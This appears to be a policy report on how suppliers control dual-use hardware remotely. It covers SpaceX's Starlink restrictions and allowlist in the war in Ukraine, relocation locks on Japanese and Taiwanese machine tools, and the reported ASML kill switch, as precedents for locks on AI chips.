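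Zelensky and Trump were due to sign a much-revised agreement on 28 February, but they quarrelled in front of reporters and the ceremony did not go ahead, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters* (2025) recounts. Starlink stayed on, so if there was a threat to cut it off, nobody carried it out.

A threat like this can be more useful than the shutdown itself. It only has to be believable, and Ukraine had already lost coverage during an offensive. Ukraine needed Starlink to fly its drones and had no substitute of similar size. The negotiators did not have to show that they could give SpaceX orders, since Zelensky could not safely assume that Musk would refuse the president he was advising. A real cut-off would have helped the Russian army and angered Ukraine's other backers. It would also have ended the leverage, because Ukraine would have had no reason to make concessions to keep a service it had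 already lost. A warning is easy to give and repeat, and if it is only spoken in a private meeting, everyone involved can deny it.

It is impossible to say whether the threat influenced Ukraine. Zelensky said the day after the Kellogg meeting that the two sides were working on an agreement, but Washington had other ways of pressing him, and the draft he was due to sign differed from those he had rejected. The threat did have a downside for the Americans, as within weeks the French satellite operator Eutelsat was discussing a partial substitute for Starlink with the European Union.

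An explicit threat may not be necessary. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Starlink was the backbone of the Ukrainian army and that "Their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off." He presented this as evidence of how much he had helped, but any Ukrainian official reading it would also have noticed that he described turning it off as his own decision.

### Should a company make these choices?

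SpaceX had respectable reasons for caution. A firm that switches on coverage for a particular attack, knowing the target, comes close to taking part in it. Russia told the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", and SpaceX's satellites were the obvious example. Putin had also threatened to use nuclear weapons that month, and US intelligence and security officials shared Musk's fear of nuclear escalation. Musk also appealed to Starlink's terms of service, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. And SpaceX was giving away much of the service in 2022, and donors can usually set limits on what they give.

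Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, rejected this reasoning in the Financial Times. He said private individuals and companies should not decide what is escalatory or "intrude into equipment our allies provided us with". His second objection is strong because SpaceX did not donate most of the terminals in Ukraine. Allied governments and private donors bought many of them, and a buyer who paid for a dish and its subscription has a better claim to be consulted than someone who received a gift.

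Musk also had interests that a government would have had to declare. Farrow notes that Tesla, Musk's car company, made half its cars in Shanghai, and that Musk told the Financial Times that Beijing disapproved of Starlink's role in Ukraine. Musk also told Kahl that he had spoken to Putin personally, though he later denied that they had discussed Ukraine. None of this shows that he acted for Russia or China, but it does mean that outsiders had no way to check whose interests he was weighing, and he did not have to answer to a parliament for the result.

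SpaceX did not apply its objection to weapons consistently. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out that the US Army had been using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets more quickly. Shotwell had presented the objection as a principle about what the technology was for. SpaceX could answer that an experiment is not a war, or that it had agreed to the Army's use and not to Ukraine's, but those would be arguments about risk and consent.

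The Crimea refusal is much easier to defend than the Kherson order. According to the corrected account, Musk declined to extend Starlink to a new place, Sevastopol, for a new purpose. Ukraine was no worse off than before it asked, except that its planners had wrongly believed they had coverage. SpaceX could have prevented that mistake by telling them where the geofence was. Around Kherson, if the insiders are right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on during a battle, without warning them. Even someone who thinks his fear of escalation was reasonable could object to that. SpaceX could have told the Pentagon or Kyiv beforehand, so that commanders could bring up radios or delay an advance. Instead, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them very little.

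SpaceX probably could not have avoided deciding where Starlink worked, because leaving every cell on would also have been a decision, and would have helped whichever army held the dishes. But it could have shared the decision with governments, under published rules and with notice of changes. That had not fully happened by July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Zelensky was then asking Trump to help him get Musk's permission to guide strikes inside Russia with Starlink.

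## What happened when SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals in February 2026?

Until 2026, all the known restrictions on Starlink during the war had hurt Ukrainian forces. The Insider's *No connection* notes that the first restriction to hurt the Russian army came in February of that year. SpaceX worked with Ukraine to cut off the terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, and tried to keep the service on for Ukrainians in the same places.

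Starlink has never officially been sold in Russia. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian units got their terminals through third countries, where front men opened the accounts, and that their use at fixed positions was widespread by 2025. Some units even mounted terminals on horses to carry the connection closer to the fighting. SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia, but Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that terminals began to work as they neared the Ukrainian border. The geofence around Russia therefore did not stop Russian troops from using Starlink in Ukraine.

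### Why a fence could not keep the Russians out

In November 2025 Russian drone units began fitting Starlink terminals to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, with a normal range of about 30 km. Operators could then steer it by live video to targets up to 100 km behind the front, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In mid-January the Russians began using terminals on the BM-35, a faster drone whose range reportedly grew to 500 km. On 26 January a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

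The next day, drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Starlink drones, though it is not certain that Starlink guided the drones that hit the train. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought the Russians had more likely used a mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another.

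SpaceX could not stop these flights by switching off ground cells, because Ukrainians were using Starlink in the same cells. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, called an allowlist "the only technical solution", according to the news agency UNN.

### Six days from speed limit to allowlist

An allowlist takes time to compile, so SpaceX began with a speed limit. By 31 January it was disconnecting terminals that moved faster than about 90 km/h. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives the threshold as 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the strike drones. SpaceX could enforce the limit without knowing who owned each terminal. But the limit left Russian terminals in trenches and command posts working, and it could not stop slow aircraft. One Russian blogger put the speed of the army's usual reconnaissance drones at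 40 to 60 km/h.

Ukraine also used Starlink to fly fast drones. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the drones' terminals kept working because they had access to the protocols of the military Starshield service.

Sources date the cut-off from 1 to 5 February, mostly because they describe different steps. The Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February, when the speed limit was already in force and SpaceX was acting on Ukraine's request. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Musk announced on 2 February that SpaceX had begun to deactivate unauthorised Russian terminals. Fedorov announced the government's resolution to allow only registered terminals the same day. Businesses could apply from 3 February, and the first batch closed at 23:59 that night, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. On the morning of 4 February, Fedorov was still urging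 commanders to send in their numbers (Interfax-Ukraine, *Fedorov calls on commanders to verify their Starlink terminals*, 2026).

SpaceX probably began its general cut-off of unregistered terminals on the night of 4 to 5 February. Russian troops reported mass outages on the 5th, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Fedorov said that day that the first registered terminals were working and the Russian ones were not. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, also dates the cut-off to 5 February.

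Army communications officers registered terminals by entering their numbers in DELTA, the military's battlefield management system, while businesses used Diia, the government's online portal. Civilians had to bring identity papers to a service centre, along with all their terminals if they owned several, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*. Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access* states that users did not have to give up ownership or share their account credentials. Ukraine compiled the list and SpaceX enforced it, so the company did not have to judge who was a legitimate user.

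Only terminals on an allowlist now worked inside a geofence that covered all of Ukraine, including the occupied parts. SpaceX no longer had to know where the front line ran, which had been the main difficulty in 2022.

### Ukrainians who lost service

The cut-off also disconnected some Ukrainian soldiers. One told Politico, as quoted by The War Zone, that unregistered military terminals had stopped working "at some places". Beskrestnov said that only Ukrainian units that had not registered in time had problems. A unit that first heard of the list on 2 February had only until the end of the next day to get into the first batch.

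Civilians had a harder time registering. Russian strikes on the power grid had left most service centres running on backup electricity, and queues formed early in the morning. The ministry updated the list once a day, and people had no way to check whether a terminal was on it. When asked who ran the database, whether SpaceX could see it and how to appeal against a block, the ministry replied that these were security matters.

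The government also had no complete inventory of terminals. The Insider reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 and that only half had come through official channels. Many soldiers were using dishes that they or volunteers had bought. No public count seems to exist of how many Ukrainian terminals lost service or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate. A longer registration period would have spared some users an outage, but it would also have given Russian units more time to arrange other communications links.

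### Did the cut-off change the fighting?

Ukrainian officials described the cutoff as a disaster for Russian forces. Beskrestnov wrote that Russian command and control had "completely collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. An unnamed General Staff source gave a more restrained account, telling Interfax-Ukraine that there were fewer attacks in some areas.

The General Staff's daily figures don't support the stronger claim. According to The Insider, they record 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. The 1 February figure was the exception, as the average for January and February was around 180 a day. The number had also fallen by 2 February, about three days before SpaceX began refusing unregistered terminals, so the cut-off cannot explain this drop. It may well have reduced assaults in particular places.

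The most widely reported effect was Ukraine's recapture of land. The French news agency AFP, using data from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, the most in so short a period since its 2023 counter-offensive. However, according to BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), which carried the AFP report, Kyiv and military analysts considered only 72 of those square kilometres to be under Russian control. Moscow's army had only claimed the other 129, some of which may never have been in Russian hands. The Insider also reports a figure of more than 200, but cites a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres for two sectors in the south.

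Some of the gains may also have been old. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Gwara Media laughed at news that Ukraine had just freed settlements near Dobropillia, saying its forces had held them for two months. The Russian army as a whole kept advancing. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Russia still made net gains in the week to 14 February, and OSW described Russian progress around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk at about the same time.

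Other things besides Starlink changed before the counterattacks. Ukraine had massed some of its best-equipped assault units in the south-east late in 2025, and more were on their way, according to Trench Art. On 10 February, the day before the period AFP measured, Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging app on which many Russian units shared coordinates and drone footage. The Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine was probably exploiting both disruptions (Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* (2026)). Their effects are hard to separate, because a unit without satellite internet often couldn't reach Telegram either. But the Russian authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, which makes the slowdown a weaker explanation than its timing suggests.

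A senior NATO official told the BBC that at least some of the Ukrainian successes in eastern Zaporizhzhia were due to the cut-off, Interfax-Ukraine reports. That is a reasonable claim, but it doesn't mean the cut-off accounts for all 200 square kilometres that Ukraine won back. The outage probably gave units already in place a good moment to attack, but nobody has shown how much ground they would have taken without it.

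The evidence is better for drones, where the mechanism is direct, since a drone steered through Starlink needs a working terminal. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had been publishing videos of strikes far behind the front, posted no such videos from the start of February until The Insider's article later that month. The Institute for the Study of War found that Rubikon kept posting strikes but stopped saying where they were. A unit might do that for secrecy, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. A Ukrainian military spokesman said on 17 February that attacks by small piloted drones had fallen in the Zaporizhzhia sector and that the Russians were dropping more glide bombs there.

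Russian accounts differ on how the cutoff affected command. The commentator Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over the fighting had "rolled back to 2022", and another blogger said most command posts had lost their video feeds. A deputy defence minister said the loss had not affected the drone forces, and a general in charge of communications said only individual units had used enemy systems, primarily to mislead the enemy. The commentators support the war and were contradicting their own defence ministry, which makes them more believable than Ukrainian officials on this point, although some were also campaigning for better equipment.

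Kolomychenko (2026) expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems" in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. This forecast fits the evidence better than claims of a catastrophe. Russian troops still had radios and cables, but decisions took longer, and moving targets became harder to hit before they got away.

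### Getting back onto the list

Russian soldiers could not make a terminal pass as Ukrainian by moving it, so Russian units looked for Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Some Ukrainians did it for money, and Ukraine's office for prisoners of war said that people in Russia were also blackmailing the families of captured soldiers into doing it. One Russian channel claimed in February to know of 200 successful registrations.

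A Ukrainian hacker group called the 256 Cyber Assault Division exploited the demand by setting up fake registration services on Telegram. By its own account, it collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals, almost $6,000 in fees and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to help the Russians. Ukraine's Defence Ministry confirmed the operation. Warnings on Russian channels suggest that the operation also made soldiers wary of anyone offering to restore their service.

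False registration later happened on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains russian agent in Dnipro* announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly used other people's personal data to arrange the registration of more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces. Dubovyk (2026), in *Dnipro Suspect Arrested Over 1,000 Smuggled Starlink Terminals*, reported the arrest on 25 July. Russia had reportedly deployed thousands of terminals in Ukraine before the cut-off, so this scheme could have restored a sizeable share of them. The agency had an interest in publicising its success, but it was also admitting that a thousand hostile terminals had got onto the list. It is not known how long they worked.

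On 10 August the Security Service of Ukraine said it had broken up two more schemes and detained three people, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026). In a case involving 76 terminals, the suspects allegedly used forged passports and had help from inside a post office (Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU has exposed two russian collaborators*).

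Khimich concludes that a service sold freely to civilians on a mass scale cannot reliably keep hostile users out, and that Ukraine must either restrict civilian purchases or accept the risk. He is right that the weak point is now registration rather than geofencing. But a false registration leaves a record, so once investigators had identified the man in Dnipro, they could block every terminal he had registered. That would have been impossible when the Russian terminals were anonymous. An allowlist needs continual policing of this kind, and so would a register of AI chips, because a legitimate buyer could register chips and then pass them on.

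### What Russia used instead

At first, Russian troops went back to older equipment. A Ukrainian communications specialist told The Insider that the soldiers opposite him had switched to radio sets and wired field telephones. Many of the radios were civilian Chinese models that need repeaters to reach beyond 10 to 15 km. Other troops laid fibre-optic cable or set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas, which Ukrainian drones then attacked.

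Russia had its own satellite internet, from the Yamal satellites of the state gas company Gazprom. They orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal, and the dishes are large and hard to set up. Soldiers complained that wind or snow could knock a dish out of alignment and that 50 gigabytes cost 6,000 roubles. A Ukrainian expert said the dishes often gave away the position of a company or battalion command post. Almost every trench had been online before the cutoff, but now only the higher levels of command would be.

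For long-range drones, Russia turned to mesh networks and to larger drones that carry small ones towards the target. Mesh networks only partly replaced Starlink, because they require several drones with the right modems to fly at once. Ukrainian estimates in February gave Russia about six months to find an alternative to Starlink or rebuild its chains of command.

By November Russia had at least the beginnings of a real substitute. Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was already using Rassvet, its new network of low-orbit satellites, for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms behind the project (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). It is unclear how many Russian units Rassvet can serve, or whether it can steer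 drones as Starlink did. The cut-off seems to have given Ukraine a clear advantage in long-range drones for several months, after which false registrations and new satellites reduced it.

### The speed limit returns, this time against Ukraine

Ukraine used that period to expand its own strikes. According to Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026), from the spring of 2026 its satellite-steered drones hit vehicles, supply routes and air defences dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the Russian front. On 14 October, Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals began losing their connections in flight. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX had restricted the accounts without warning.

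Accounts of the first days differ. Meduza reported that the connection dropped above 160 km/h on 14 October, above 60 to 80 km/h the next day, and then only at a higher speed. A person in Ukraine's Defence Ministry told Reuters on 15 October that terminals were working at up to 160 km/h. Different units may have faced different limits, and one brigade said its crews had to keep testing how fast they could fly.

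Oko Gora, a group that counts strikes from public footage, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than its average for the previous month. One day's count is a rough measure, since weather alone can ground drones, but commanders described the same problem. A drone that has to fly slowly is easier to shoot down, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

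Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but did not say who gave it (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior US official replied that "No such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether somebody else made one. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections.

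A speed limit is easier to use than the full shutoff that American negotiators reportedly threatened during the 2025 minerals talks. The October limit hurt Ukraine's drone operations but left most of the army's communications working, and whoever controlled it could tighten or relax it from day to day. Ukraine requested the February limit and ran the allowlist, but did not control the Starshield exemption that its fast drones depended on.

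The restrictions ended on 24 October, but on 12 November Zelensky said they were back (Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026)). Two Ukrainian military sources told Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, that at the end of November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, so a drone could fly at full speed until it crossed into them and then had to slow down or lose its link. One of the sources said that some missions had suffered extremely heavy losses and that the army had cancelled others.

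## Have makers' locks kept machine tools and chipmaking machines under control?

SpaceX can enforce limits on Starlink because a terminal is useless without its satellites, but machine tools work without any outside signal. These computer-controlled lathes and mills cut metal to fine tolerances for decades, and the same machine can make car parts or missile parts. Japanese makers have fitted many of them with relocation detectors for nearly 20 years. The detector is the closest precedent for a lock on AI chips, because makers adopted it to stop diversion and have sold it to ordinary customers around the world.

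### From a moved machine to an unlock code

In the late 2000s the American arm of Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese machine-tool maker, announced that all its new machines would carry a detector that senses when they are moved. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that a machine that has been moved will not restart until the owner gets a pass code from Mazak. The code changes with every move, so an old one will not work. The magazine called this the first use of the technology to prevent breaches of US and Japanese export rules.

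Some detectors combine GPS with a gyroscope, which helps because satellite signals are weak inside a factory, while others react to vibration. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, reproduces a standard plate warning that the machine will stop working "when a vibration beyond regulation is applied" or when someone relocates it. A hard enough knock could presumably lock a machine that nobody has moved.

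The German-Japanese maker DMG Mori checks the new site in person. According to its *Export Control*, it puts GPS-based detectors on all its machines. Before a machine can run, export-control staff register the coordinates of the site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading next to the machine, which must match the registered coordinates. If the owner has moved the machine without permission, it stays locked.

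Taiwan has developed two versions of its own, a hardware detector and a software one. Its machine tool industry came under pressure in February 2024, when the Taipei Times (2024) reported a Washington Post finding that one Russian company had imported more than $20 million of Taiwanese machine tools in about a year. The government tightened export controls in March and said in November that exports to Russia had stopped, according to Taiwan News. The specification describing both detectors, TMTS's *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), is dated that December.

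The hardware version of the lock has a sensor with backup power, so it keeps recording movement when the machine is off. The controller locks if the machine is moved more than a set distance. To unlock it, a service engineer on site connects a laptop to the controller and the internet. Staff at the maker in Taiwan then log in to the laptop, check the laptop's position on a map, unlock the machine and record the machine's new location.

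The software version uses a QR code instead of a motion sensor. Three to six months after shipment, the controller displays the QR code, which the customer scans with a phone. The maker's website checks the phone's location and issues a second code. If nobody enters that code within seven days, the machine locks. A dishonest customer could photograph the QR code and have a friend scan it at the approved address, a trick that location verification for AI chips also has to deal with. The designers therefore want the maker's staff or another trusted person to enter the second code at the machine.

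The software version is triggered by time, so it works more like an expiring licence than a detector. It can catch a machine that a smuggler diverted before installation, but only if whoever makes the visit is honest.

### What is law and what is company policy?

Japan's trade ministry, METI, controls exports of machine tools above certain levels of precision, and buyers sign assurances about how they will use them. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA, 2024) tells users that these commitments last until the machine wears out or they scrap it. Under the rules, fitting a relocation detector is mainly a way to qualify for lighter treatment.

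Normally a buyer promises to get the exporter's consent before moving a machine. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice that replaced a narrower one from 2009, waives that procedure for moves within the country if the machine has a relocation detector and its ownership and the right to use it stay the same. In return, the maker must guarantee that the detector will disable the machine after any move off its original floor, even to another storey of the same building. The maker also controls the passwords. When the buyer asks for one, the maker must get the exporter's agreement, and the exporter must check whether the buyer has broken its assurances.

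In March 2014, METI made the detector compulsory for sales of controlled machines from stock in a group of countries. In these sales, a local dealer imports machines before finding buyers for them. In a 2015 letter, *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて*, the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC accepted the requirement for China and India, because dealers there could now hold stock for the first time. It asked METI to exempt seven other places, including Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, where dealers had previously been able to sell from stock without detectors.

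METI has since added another incentive. Its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) explains that exporters can now ship machine tools with detectors to certain countries under a bulk licence, instead of applying separately for each shipment.

None of this obliges Mazak or DMG Mori to put detectors on every machine, so doing so is company policy. Moody, in *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, repeated another website's claim that the US government requires it, but cautioned that it "seems to be" a requirement. The trade press treated Mazak's decision as voluntary, and Vernyi, in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, praised the company for going "beyond the letter of the law". The Taiwanese specification doesn't mention a legal duty either, and just lists people to contact about the two systems.

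Makers had a legal reason to lock their machines voluntarily, since a company that can show it did so is in a better position if one of them turns up in Iran. Vernyi recalls that a court case over illegal exports ended in June 2007 with a fine of about $350,000 for Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring devices, and a three-year ban on some of its exports. Four former executives received prison sentences.

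### What it costs an honest owner

Moody describes an owner who bought a Mori Seiki mill outright and found that it shut down if he moved it at all, then would not restart without a code from the maker. Vernyi thought that moving a locked machine across the plant would be "no big deal", because the maker would simply issue a code, but this owner disagreed. The code may arrive quickly, but production stops until it does, and the owner cannot take the machine to another maker for a second opinion.

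According to Moody, makers were also using locks designed for export control to help repossess machines from customers who had fallen behind on their lease payments. Readers of his article warned that if a maker went out of business, an owner whose building lease then ran out could be left with several tonnes of scrap. Neither METI's notice nor DMG Mori's account explains who would issue the codes in that case.

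The locks also make machines harder to resell. Mazak's American president, Brian Papke, admitted to Vernyi that some buyers might think the detector reduced the value of their equipment, and that Mazak might lose business. A second-hand buyer needs the original maker's cooperation before the machine will run, so the maker can effectively veto the sale. The lock is meant to stop sales to buyers such as an Iranian weapons programme, but it also hinders sales to local workshops, where it has no security benefit. The maker cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart without checking.

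The JMTBA asks users to consult their supplier before they merge, go bankrupt, scrap a machine or evacuate one from a natural disaster. It asks them to do the same if their own government orders them to move a machine. An owner given such an order would have to choose between obeying it and keeping the machine working.

Part of the burden falls on small makers. CISTEC's survey of its members found that adding a detector made a small lathe completely uncompetitive on price. Only certain people may enter the password, so a company without a local service network had to fly someone out from Japan. Members also complained that the rule punished honest dealers for promises others had broken.

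More serious accusations circulate in China, with little evidence to support them. *日本嚴控五軸機床軟硬體出口 衝擊大陸航空、半導體、軍工等精密製造* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, repeats a claim by the Chinese commentator Liu Ge that after a factory moved a Japanese machine and changed a setting, the Japanese side locked it remotely and charged a high fee to unlock it. The article names neither the factory nor the maker. A relocation detector would have locked the machine without any command from Japan, so the story may describe an ordinary lock that the owner mistook for a hostile act.

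### Do the locks work?

Industry correspondence contains some evidence that detectors do stop diverted machines. JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021) asked METI not to count an unauthorised move or resale as a breach if the detector had tripped and the machine could not cut metal. The exporter would prove this with three photographs, showing the whole machine, the lock message and the serial number. The two bodies probably proposed this procedure because they had come across locked machines in the wrong place.

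The evidence on deterrence in the same letter is less encouraging. The letter concedes that machine tools account for almost all breaches of the assurances that buyers of controlled goods sign. Many of these breaches may be innocent, such as when an owner moves premises and forgets to ask. But they mean that many owners move or sell their machines without permission, whether or not they know about the lock.

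The association relies on dealers as well as sensors. JMTBA's notice to dealers, *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), asks them to look around whenever they visit a customer on other business. They should check that the machine is still there, that nobody has altered it, and that it is not doing military work. They should also check whether another company in the same building is in the arms trade.

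Russia is a much harder test because its arms industry badly needed foreign machines. Before the 2022 invasion, the country imported between 70% and 90% of its computer-controlled machine tools, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), a Ukrainian investigation. Ukraine's military intelligence service has identified nearly 1,400 Western (including Japanese) machines at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. DMG Mori made more of them than any other company.

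GUR's *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"* (2024) listed 1,104 machines in August 2024. The count rose by 300 over the following year, but the added machines may have arrived earlier, because analysts find machines in factory videos, leasing contracts and procurement records, some of which are many years old. From the dates of this material, StateWatch estimates that over 80% of the machines probably reached the plants before the invasion.

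A relocation detector can do nothing about those machines now. Suppose a maker delivered a mill to a Russian factory in 2016, checked the address and issued the code. The factory could then switch from car parts to missile parts, or have been making missile parts all along, and the detector would not trip because the mill had not moved. StateWatch notes that such sales were not officially banned before the invasion and that makers often assumed the work would be civilian. The mistake was selling and unlocking the machine, and afterwards only a remote lock, an expiring licence or a withdrawal of support could have any effect. AI chips present the same problem if a customer installs them lawfully and later puts them to a forbidden use.

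The remaining machines, fewer than 280 of those identified, are the ones that detectors might have stopped. There are certainly others that nobody has found. *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped*, an investigation by the Russian news outlet IStories, found that Russia imported at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth of computer-controlled machines and components in 2023, much of it through Turkey and China. DMG Mori products made up 295 million roubles of that. The trade in Japanese Tsugami lathes was larger. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) reports that hundreds of them reached Russia, mostly through Chinese suppliers, in deliveries worth $62 million.

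If DMG Mori puts a detector on every machine and only its own staff can clear it, the machines that arrived in 2023 should not have worked. Nobody has published an account of what happened to them. Part of the total was components, which have no detector. Some of the machines may predate the policy, someone may have obtained the codes, or the machines may be idle. It is also not known whether the Tsugami lathes had detectors.

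Users have also defeated some locks and activation keys, though no public data show how often. A state arms plant has time, engineers and a machine it can take apart, as did the thieves who stole the harvesters from Melitopol.

An unlocking procedure is also only as reliable as the people who carry it out. According to StateWatch, DMG Mori's internal investigation found that former employees of three Russian entities had sold 122 machines without management's approval. It isn't clear whether these machines had detectors. But the company relies on a visit from a trusted member of staff as its safeguard, and some of the people with inside access in Russia seem to have been working against the company.

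DMG Mori also lost its factory in Ulyanovsk, which Vladimir Putin transferred to the Russian state in February 2024, and no detector protects a maker against that kind of loss. The plant was soon working for the defence industry again, and Russian media claim that it has exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models.

Kamil Galeev, whose research group Rhodus studied the machines in Russian missile plants, told IStories that makers know far more than they admit. He said many can monitor their equipment in real time and often withhold activation keys, so a plant has to contact the maker before a newly installed machine will start. He wants makers to disclose these monitoring functions publicly or face prosecution. If he is right about the keys, makers could have kept some of the later machines from starting by refusing to issue keys for them. He gave no example of a maker that knowingly issued a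 key to an arms plant after the invasion.

Withdrawal of support had a more visible effect than any lock. The Kalashnikov Concern, a state-owned arms maker, reported in 2022 that it was having trouble obtaining and maintaining machine tools, and announced that it would build its own. According to StateWatch, Kalashnikov aimed to build 100 machines in 2022 and 160 in 2023. Even so, Galeev said in 2024 that Russia's stock of machines was holding up because plants could still buy the parts and consumables they needed.

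### Can ASML switch off its machines in Taiwan?

The best-known claim about a lock on factory equipment concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, including those used for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. Each is about the size of a bus and sells for more than €200 million. The biggest customer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips in Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own.

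In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story also carried by the Bangkok Post, that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that US officials had privately expressed concern about an attack. Two others said that the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, and that the company had reassured officials it could shut the machines down. ASML regularly services and updates its machines, and the sources said it could use this process to force a shut-off that "would act as a kill switch". Another version of the story, South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, reports that TSMC could also disable the machines.

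Nobody has confirmed this on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and two US departments did not respond. ASML also declined to comment to TNW (2024), a technology news site. TNW pointed to a description on ASML's website of software that "steers and controls" its lithography systems, and thought it quite likely that this software included a kill switch. That is only an inference from the design, and almost any modern machine has software that controls it.

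TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had hinted at something similar in an interview with CNN the previous September. "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable," he said. Liu did not mention a switch, and a factory that depends on foreign suppliers could stop for many other reasons.

The claim rests on unnamed sources, as the Melitopol story does, but it is somewhat better supported because two people described the same assurance from ASML to the Dutch government. However, they reported only what ASML said it could do, and there is no public account of a test. ASML had a strong incentive to reassure the government. The United States and Taiwan would also benefit if China believed it could not capture the machines in working order, since that belief might discourage an invasion about as well even if the switch did not exist.

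### Why servicing may matter more than a switch

The sources also told Bloomberg that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. To disable captured machines, ASML would only have to stop sending parts and engineers, which it could do even if the war had cut Taiwan's internet connection.

Withdrawing service stops machines more slowly than a remote shut-off. The sources did not say how quickly the machines would fail, and some ASML customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves under their service contracts. If TSMC's engineers stayed and cooperated, they might keep some machines going until the spare parts ran out. A remote lock could stop the machines in the meantime, and the lack of servicing would make the lock harder for the occupier to undo.

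Lack of know-how is a further obstacle. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that obtaining a machine does not provide the experience needed to maintain it and run it competitively. An EUV machine holds thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment can ruin the output. They accept that Chinese engineers could still learn a good deal about the components from a captured machine. A lock would not prevent that, because engineers can take apart a machine that is switched off.

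In 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, where export rules have never allowed one. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the company's reply that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. ASML argued that anyone could hardly move such a machine, let alone run it, without the company knowing, because it weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. The US government has not made any evidence public.

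ASML also circulated a document in Washington, which Bloomberg saw. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the document reports 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 retired by customers, none of them in China. It also says that ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" and that customers cannot move a machine without ASML's help.

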